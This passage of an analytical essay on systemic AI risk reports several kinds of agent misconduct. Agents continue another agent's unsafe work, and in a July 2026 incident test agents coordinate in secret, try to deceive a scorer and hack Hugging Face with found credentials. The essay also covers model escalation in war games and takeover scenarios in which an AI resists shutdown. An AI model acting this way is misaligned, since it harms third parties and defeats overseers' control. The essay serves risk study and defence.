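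The same methods failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious of what they read and unrelated posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages but no sign that they had been very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

### Continuing another agent's unsafe work

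Behaviour can also spread without any instruction to copy it. An agent that would not start a harmful task might continue one that another agent had begun. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent built a test called RogueHandoff-20 to measure this.

The test has 20 scenarios, on subjects such as medical privacy, refunds and software releases, and each has three versions. In the normal version, the agent receives a legitimate task. In the second, someone asks it directly to do something prohibited. In the third, it inherits a record in which another agent has investigated the task and is about to take the prohibited action, and it receives only the message "Continue". The table shows how often agents carried out the harmful action.

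| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent's record on normal tasks, or even its refusal of direct requests, can therefore be a misleading guide to how it will behave after exposure. The Qwen model provides little evidence for this finding, because it carried out nearly every direct request anyway.

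The final step of the record seems to matter a great deal. When DeepSeek agents received only the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the record, none took the harmful action. But none completed the task safely either; they ran out of time or left it unresolved. The fact that they did no harm is therefore not evidence that they recognized the problem.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a rare mistake could start an outbreak if other agents copy it. If one task in 10,000 produces such a mistake, and the tasks are independent, there is a 99% chance of at least one mistake in 50,000 tasks. Whether the mistake then spreads depends on *R*.

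They caution that their experiment does not show a self-sustaining cascade. It covers a single handoff and does not measure whether the second agent would pass the behaviour to a third, so it does not provide an estimate of *R*. A model with weakened safeguards wrote the unsafe records, and agents might respond differently to mistakes that arise naturally. Each model attempted each scenario only once per version. Observing no harm in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

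### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

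OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be hacked in the way the test requires. Many agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another.

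One agent started the main board late on 8 July. Within three hours 53 agents had posted on it, and within six hours 76 had. They shared techniques, assigned one another work and began large joint projects to deceive the automated scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read records of their work and disqualify cheats, and many attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked.

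On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials on the internet and shared them. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read private files on the company's servers. Participation then rose rapidly from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. According to the investigators, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help their peers. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious in reasoning quoted in the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

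In terms of the factors that make up *R*, few agents encountered the board, but most of those active on it adopted the plan. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, 1,200 would be 6% of them. The 90% participation rate does not apply to agents in general, because most of those that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat.

These figures do not give a value for *R*. A message on a shared board can reach every reader at once, and nobody has worked out how many others each agent recruited. The number of participants grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Since most agents shared a model and many had impossible tasks, some would probably have behaved alike without any contact.

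The boards are evidence of independent discovery, because the agent that started the main board did not know that others had begun using a different one a few hours earlier. The attack is better evidence of spread, since hundreds of agents changed their plans after one of them shared what it had found.

The attack slowed after about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably shut them down, but could not identify it. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents cheat. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

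The message board remained after the attack. A later group of agents found it after 13 July and adopted the first group's technique for proving who had written a message. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, before restarting its experiments. Agents were exchanging messages again within about a day of the restart, because erasing the board had not changed the conditions that led them to communicate.

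OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The independent investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how much damage the attack did or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out deception. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. A LessWrong commenter argued that outside investigators should have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation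 Safety Board has after accidents.

### The influence of well-connected agents

In the document simulations, one reading was often enough to affect an assistant. Shared habits can spread differently, because an agent may change only after several others have influenced it, as in Watts's model of cascades. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. Their simulated agents met in pairs, and each tried to pick the same word as its partner from two options, based on its five most recent meetings.

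After a population of 10,000 agents had settled on one word, the researchers made some of them always choose the other word and measured how many it took to change the whole population's choice. The table gives the median share for two kinds of network.

| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
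| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The order was the same in every condition, but the share of committed agents needed to change a word choice ranged from almost none to nearly the whole population. The simulated behaviour came from older models, including GPT-4o, and choosing a word is much simpler than adopting an unsafe plan. The study is therefore better evidence that position matters than evidence about how many agents an attacker would need.

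### Lowering the reproduction number

Defenders have to prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of transmissions to stop an outbreak from growing, according to the herd immunity formula. This threshold is 40% for the average early *R* of 1.66 in the document simulations, 24% for Luna and 53% for Kimi.

A warning can lower the chance that an agent adopts a self-spreading idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about such ideas to agents' instructions, which made them almost completely immune. The warning still worked after the researchers searched for messages that could overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded affected ones to remove the idea from their files. If a warning worked equally well in the document simulations, giving it to a random 40% of assistants would be just enough to bring the average *R* down to 1.

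However, resistance to the attacks tried so far may not last. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 109 trial runs to find an instruction that spread well between GPT-OSS-120B assistants and 4,002 to find one for Luna. The Luna search had made little progress after about 2,000 runs. Using Luna for the whole search cost only about $200. A similar search on the more advanced Grok 4.6 was stopped after 571 runs because of the cost, and the paper does not claim that Grok 4.6 is immune.

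Screening can stop an instruction from reaching an assistant's memory. The same researchers tested a classifier that detected all 104 affected memories in their main test, but it also flagged all 24 legitimate instructions they tried, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. When they changed the classifier's question to whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it wrongly flagged only four of the 24. In an earlier test with the original question, it missed four of five false beliefs that came without instructions.

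Because a few assistants and documents cause much of the spread, screening the most widely read files should prevent more of it per file than screening at random. Organizations can often identify these files by checking who opens them. Blocking unapproved outside connections would stop the version of the attack that relied on an external service, but not the weaker version that didn't use one.

Separating agents reduces exposure only if the separation works. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one coding tool's default set-up, they could pass data between two runs that were supposed to be separate, and turning off the receiving run's network access prevented this. Another tool's standard set-up blocked this kind of transfer. Wu and colleagues recommend testing directly for such connections, including ones that persist from one run to the next.

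Stopping affected agents sooner also lowers *R*, just as isolating sick people early does. But even after its memory is erased, an agent can adopt the same instruction again from an old file. In the simplest epidemic model without lasting immunity, an outbreak with an *R* of 1.66 settles at about 40% of agents affected at any time instead of dying out. Operators therefore need to clean the shared files as well as the agents.

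Training agents to make fewer mistakes of their own would reduce how often outbreaks start, but would not by itself lower *R* once one had begun. Wu and colleagues therefore also propose training agents to check whether they have permission before they continue another agent's work, though they have not tested this. They cite *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which found that some measures that reduced the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at collaborating.

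## Shared AI models and automated decisions that fail together

AI agents that run on the same model can fail at the same time, even if they are kept apart so that they can't influence one another. Suppose 100 firms each have an AI system that makes a serious error on 1% of days. If the systems are independent, an average of one firm errs per day, more than five err on the same day about once in five years, and the chance that all 100 err on a given day is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If the firms share one system, the average is still one firm per day, but all 100 err together three or four times a year.

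No firm could tell from its own history whether its errors coincide with other firms' errors, because it has an error on 1% of days either way. Partial sharing is also dangerous. If a tenth of each firm's errors come from a component that all the firms use, and the rest are independent, all the firms err together about once in three years.

These are common-cause failures, since no firm's error leads to another's, so fixing one firm's system early would protect only that firm.

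### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured recent case, which did not involve AI, began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed the computers. About 8.5 million devices were disabled, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

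CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed each computer separately, and the fault did not spread between them. A machine that was off for the 78 minutes when the update was being sent out was safe even if every other machine in the building crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update hit fewer than 1% of Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, a company that analyses such risks for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had a total of $5.4 billion in direct losses.

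If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases. They would also suit an AI company that replaces the model behind thousands of products.

*The AI Resilience Challenge* (Zurich Insurance Group and University of St. Gallen, November 2026) uses the outage to illustrate shared dependence on technology. It distinguishes concentration, in which many organizations rely on one provider, from correlation, in which systems from different providers make similar errors because they have similar data, designs or decision logic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between the failure of one widely used model and the synchronized failure of several. It criticizes the EU's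 AI Act for presuming systemic risk mainly from the computing power used to train a model, which can miss a small model built into critical infrastructure.

Correlated errors are harder to notice than outages because every system keeps running. Zurich advises firms to trace their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and to test whether they can override the systems or switch to alternatives. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread across entire industries. But the evidence consists of 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

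### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement can arise without a shared flaw, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others.

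Models that erred on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote doesn't show which one.

If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

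$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters.

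Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel worth more than 1/*ρ*, or 2.6 independent votes. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the Federal Reserve reach a similar conclusion about finance in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which describes a shared model as an exposure that adding agents cannot dilute.

Companies also use one AI model to check another's work, and a mistake that both make passes unnoticed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept a false claim as

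$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that each accepts it and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In one of their tests, which read the models' internal activity, *ρ* averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model accepts a quarter of false claims, that difference lowers the chance of a joint mistake from 13% to 11%. Reducing each model's own error rate from 25% to 20% lowers it further, to 10%, even within one family.

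In tests on 15 models, choosing a checker from a different model family lowered the rate of joint mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Buying the checker from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, and choosing a more accurate checker usually helps more.

A user can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If two models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. If both say only that 61 is larger, their answers are wrong but consistent, so the method doesn't detect the error. It detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers.

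### When every model is wrong

The correlation between the errors of each pair of models does not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions, with two possible patterns of errors.

| Question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

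In both patterns, each model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models are both wrong on one question in four, the rate expected if their errors were independent. An analyst who measured only pairs would therefore judge the two patterns equally safe, even though all three models fail together on one question in four in pattern 2 and never in pattern 1.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the prediction based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few errors in the answer key would inflate it, because a wrong key marks correct answers as failures. But the prediction method resembles one that banks used before 2008 to estimate how many loans would default together. Both methods work reasonably well for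 ordinary losses but underestimate the chance that everything fails at once.

### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

A shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that each hire one person. The firms hire in random order, and each can either rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

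Suppose there are three applicants, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own staff rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. (Each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely if staff produce it, and 0.46 times as likely if the algorithm does.) The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
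|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 1.236, less than the 1.241 it would have averaged if neither had adopted it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second-ranked applicant, and its own staff have no chance to spot a good applicant whom the first firm overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy.

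The loss here is only half of one per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. Individual applicants may still suffer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Careful recruiters would also agree on rejecting some people, so the 20% is not a count of mistakes. These losses are a reason to care about monoculture, but they accumulate steadily from one hiring round to the next, so they are not a tail risk.

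### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems are more dangerous together when they also react to one another. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven language models in simulated bank runs and similar situations, and found that individually capable agents do not automatically form a stable system. Simpler trading programs had already shown this in 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour.

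*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of the CFTC and the SEC, two American regulators, traces that day's crash to trading in E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. |
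| 14:41–14:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought many of the contracts, start selling them. The price falls about 3%. |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely with one another. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 14:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |

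The fund company's program was set to sell contracts at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought them and quickly resold them to each other. This raised trading volume even though few new buyers had arrived, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had taken more than five hours to complete a sale of similar size, using methods that also took account of price and time.

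By the time trading paused, the value of waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of its level that morning. The five-second pause was enough for some of the selling pressure to ease and for buyers to return, because the programs' losses came from the speed of the sales, not from news about the companies in the index.

Individual shares kept falling after the pause. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved sharply, which protected each firm but left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier values, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Most prices had returned to normal by about 15:00.

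People still disagree about what started the crash. The exchange objected that the fund company accounted for less than 9% of trading while its program ran. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-Mini market with orders he meant to cancel. Neither point changes the account of how the fall accelerated.

### AI agents that manage people's savings

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage part of ordinary investors' wealth. Each agent forms a view of 20 stocks, checks its client's safety rules every day and trades. Half of the agents cut their shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve theirs when a client's losses exceed 15%. The agents' trades move prices, which can trigger other agents' safety rules.

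Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents caused the share index to fall by at least 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as those caused by an automated adviser with the same views that reviewed each client only once a month. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who monitored only volatility would miss the danger.

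Surprisingly, the falls were no larger when more agents used the same AI model. Agents that share an opinion usually move money from one stock to another, which crowds clients into the same stocks without pulling down the whole market. But the safety rules make agents sell all their stocks at once, so the remedies that worked changed the rules and the speed of trading.

| Remedy, with agents managing 5% of the market | Change in the worst falls |
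|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten AI providers | 0% |
| Add random variation to each agent's views | 0% to +12% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Cap the agents' trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Vary the safety rules from client to client | −52% |
| Combine the last three | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Using several providers helped when only one of them failed. When Kohli fed false bad news to a provider serving 80% of the agents, the market fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the provider served 10%. Having more providers made no difference if all of them received the false news.

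Feedback can enlarge a fall further. If each 1% drop makes agents sell enough to cause another drop of *κ*%, and so on, the total fall is 1/(1 − *κ*) times the first drop. This is the formula for a branching process, with *κ* in place of *R*. In most of the simulations *κ* was small, because each additional sale moved the price less than the one before, and Kohli could forecast the worst falls equally well without *κ*. Most of the simulated damage therefore seems to come from agents following similar rules at the same time, and only a little from sales that cause more sales.

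Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 40% fall of early 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined remedies, they deepened it by only 2.5 points. In the slower decline of 2008, the market fell slightly less with the agents than without them, because they had sold early and were buying again by the time it reached its low.

There is too little real AI-managed trading yet to check these figures. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Other investors appear only in the price formula, whereas real bargain hunters might buy what the agents sell. The finding that variety among providers does not help also depends on the agents mostly choosing between stocks. The test with false news suggests that variety would matter much more if a popular model advised all its clients to leave the stock market.

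### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has the authority to pause both sides of a military crisis the way an exchange can pause all trading for five seconds. Researchers have therefore used war games to test how language models behave when they make the decisions.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, often abruptly, and in rare cases launched nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The models are now long out of date, but the design is still relevant because one model controlled all eight countries in each run. The countries therefore shared any tendency to escalate,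 and none was run by a more cautious model that could offset it.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they sent signals to the other side and chose actions from an escalation ladder adapted from Herman Kahn's. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never surrendered or gave the other side what it wanted. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

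The 95% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the same three models played all 21 games under similar rules. No humans played, so there is also no direct comparison. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who took part were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Their scenarios differed from Payne's, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

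*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, made a closer comparison by giving 214 national security experts, in teams, a fictional US-China crisis and having older OpenAI models simulate the same teams. Humans and models broadly agreed on many choices, but the simulated teams could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. The gap between humans and models was therefore much smaller than a reader of Payne's headline result might expect.

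Models may behave differently outside a game. They can often identify a scenario as fictional, and much of the text about nuclear crises in their training data is fiction or strategic theory, in which escalation is central to the plot or argument. The game's designer also chooses the goals, deadlines and available actions. A real government would be more likely to consult a model than to let it decide, and its leaders could call the other side. Payne's results are good evidence that safety training does not guarantee restraint in every setting, but they do not show how likely a government using such models would be to launch a nuclear weapon.

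A model that only gives advice could still contribute to a war. If two rival governments consulted the same model, or different models with correlated errors, both might overestimate the benefit of striking first. That bias would raise the chance of escalation at every step of a crisis, and neither government would discover it by checking the advice against a second model.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

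The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it. None of these is a binding treaty, and outsiders would find it very hard to verify what software a country has put into its command system.

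The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 commitment because it mentions only the decision, not the information behind it. A president could keep the sole power to launch and still rely on AI to judge whether a warning is real. Barrett and colleagues used an estimate of about three minutes for the United States to respond, in a crisis, to missiles from a nearby submarine, which would leave a president almost no time to question that judgement.

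## Whether advanced AI belongs in the same class of risk

Pandemics and nuclear wars can both kill millions of people, although one grows through countless infections and the other through a few decisions. Five questions cover both, and they apply to AI as well:

1. Can one failure cause others?
2. Can the reproduction number *R* exceed 1 outside a laboratory?
3. Do many parts share a cause of failure?
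4. Can the harm spread faster than people correct it?
5. Can the worst loss be irreversible?

A tail risk need not pass every test. COVID-19 passed the tests for contagion, *R* and speed, but humanity has recovered from every pandemic so far. A large asteroid could end civilization even though it isn't contagious. AI could cause disasters in several ways, and they don't all pass the same tests.

| | Populations of AI agents | Shared models in infrastructure | One system that seizes control |
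|---|---|---|---|
| One failure causes others | Yes | If the systems depend on or react to each other | Not necessary |
| *R* above 1 outside a laboratory | Plausible but unproven | Plausible but unproven | Not necessary |
| Shared cause | Often, because many agents run on one model | Yes | Yes, the system itself |
| Faster than correction | Yes, for several days in July 2026 | Yes, for minutes or hours in similar systems without AI | Depends on whether growth makes it harder to stop |
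| Irreversible loss | Only if agents can destroy something irreplaceable | Only if recovery fails too | Yes |

### Populations of AI agents

Unsafe behaviour has spread between AI agents both in simulations and during the attack on Hugging Face. In the simulations with shared documents, *R* was above 1 at first, but the researchers had arranged which agents read which documents. Attempts to spread messages that cause unsafe behaviour on Moltbook, a real network, had little success. The evidence that one agent can affect another is therefore much stronger than the evidence that outbreaks would keep growing in ordinary use.

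Older software has already spread with an *R* above 1 on the open internet. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 servers. The number doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. An instruction passed between AI agents should usually spread more slowly, because another agent has to read and adopt it.

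An outbreak can be much slower than Slammer and still spread faster than people can respond. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), voluntary EU guidance for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cyberattack. An outbreak that doubles every six hours grows 256-fold in two days and about a millionfold in five. A company can act before it has to inform regulators, but the reporting period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, and OpenAI did not know in July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

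Agents can also fail together without any harmful instruction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Testing agents one at a time can miss all three. This classification strengthens the case that one agent's behaviour can harm a whole group, but it does not show how large these failures can become.

Operators can usually end an outbreak by shutting down the agents and cleaning their files. Sienicki and Sienicki note an exception, in which one action by an AI system could start a chain of failures that continues without any further AI activity. For example, shutting down an agent does not restart a power grid it has brought down. But people can repair a grid, so an outbreak among agents would cause irreversible loss only if the agents had access to something that people could not restore.

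### Shared models in infrastructure

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI resembles other complex systems in which small failures can cascade into very large ones. They consider how connected AI is to other systems a central factor in the danger, and expect AI in closed environments to pose less severe risks.

Kolt and colleagues argue in part that AI failures can share a cause. Many products run on the same few models, so a small defect in one model can appear in every product that uses it. The defect may also affect more of the model's behavior than it first seems to. They cite research in which models that wrote insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated settings. A company that found only the coding fault might leave the other problems in place.

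Shared defects like these are common-cause failures. For the harm to multiply, the affected systems must also depend on one another. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an AI system that controls the water supply to data centres that run AI systems. If the water fails, the data centres overheat, and the AI that controls the water may stop too. Power stations and communication servers depend on each other in the same way, and this mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into an abrupt collapse.

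Errors could also pass from one generation of models to the next, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. A bias that grew by 20% with each generation would be about two and a half times as large after five generations. If developers instead filtered out a fifth of it each time, it would shrink to about a third of its original size over the same period. Kolt and colleagues report that training on AI-written data can make models worse in some circumstances, but that it has also been central to building some of the better models.

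Their case is weakest where it moves from possible connections to actual ones. The water example is hypothetical, and the theory of interdependent networks they cite comes from abstract models. In more detailed simulations of a power grid and its communication system, closer links usually made the system more robust. To learn whether AI brings infrastructure nearer to a threshold, researchers would have to map which services rely on which models and how long each can run without them.

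### A single system that seizes control

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the traditional worry about AI as a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over resources and prevents people from switching it off, because both help it make more paperclips.

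Such a takeover could be a tail risk even if no failure caused another. Suppose, for illustration, that it would kill everyone and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the expected toll would be 820,000 deaths a year, about the same as from falls. But deaths from falls change slowly from year to year, whereas there is a 99% chance that a century would pass without a takeover, leaving no past deaths on record to warn of the risk.

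In Kasirzadeh's account of the decisive route, an AI system spreads its influence through a network of markets, supply chains and power grids. These connections determine how much the system can reach, but failures need not spread from one part to the next, because the system could attack each part directly.

The growth of the system's power can multiply too. In Kasirzadeh's account, more computing power makes the system better at acquiring still more, and also makes it harder to stop. The second effect matters a great deal. Suppose a system tries to double its resources again and again, and people have a 50% chance of stopping it at each attempt. Only one system in 1,024 would complete ten doublings, and people would eventually stop every one. Now suppose that each doubling halves the chance of stopping it, from 50% to 25%, then 12.5% and so on. The chance that nobody ever stops it is

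$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-k}\right) \approx 0.29$$

and most systems that survive the first attempt escape for good.

A larger takeover would also be easier to notice, and governments would try harder to stop it. If those effects outweighed the system's growing strength, the chance of stopping it would rise with each doubling. The disagreement about takeover is therefore largely over whether human control weakens or strengthens as a system gains power, and experience with less capable systems cannot settle it.

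In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The July attack later showed that hundreds of agents could pursue an unauthorized plan for days, but they gained little from it and did not resist being shut out in any way that threatened human control.

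### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh proposes a second, "accumulative" route, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse. Unlike a decisive catastrophe, which comes from one system, an accumulative one comes from many. The two routes also differ in how quickly the harm develops and in how it spreads, since the smaller harms at first affect only particular parts of society.

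The article illustrates the second route with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given criminals a way into important networks, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and distrust from years of disinformation makes the unrest worse. Governments struggle to cooperate because each faces its own crises and failing infrastructure, and regional conflicts become larger wars.

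Gradual damage can produce a sudden collapse, as in the model of power lines that share a load. If AI slowly used up society's spare capacity, each harm might look tolerable until one more caused a collapse. Accumulative catastrophe would then begin with mostly additive harm and end with a cascade.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that modern societies are far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted the whole world. But COVID-19 is better evidence that harm can spread worldwide than that it can be irreversible, because economies and supply chains recovered.

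The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should look for measurable warning signs, but acknowledges that researchers still have to model the feedback and check the models against data. Until they do, the scenario is a reason to investigate the route, but we cannot use it to estimate how likely the route is.

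In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish catastrophes, which affect roughly a tenth of humanity or more but allow eventual recovery, from existential losses, which don't allow recovery. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population and still belongs to the first group. They mention in a footnote that a collapse from which no civilization ever recovers seems possible but extremely improbable. The accumulative route could therefore lead to a disaster as large as a nuclear war without causing an existential loss.

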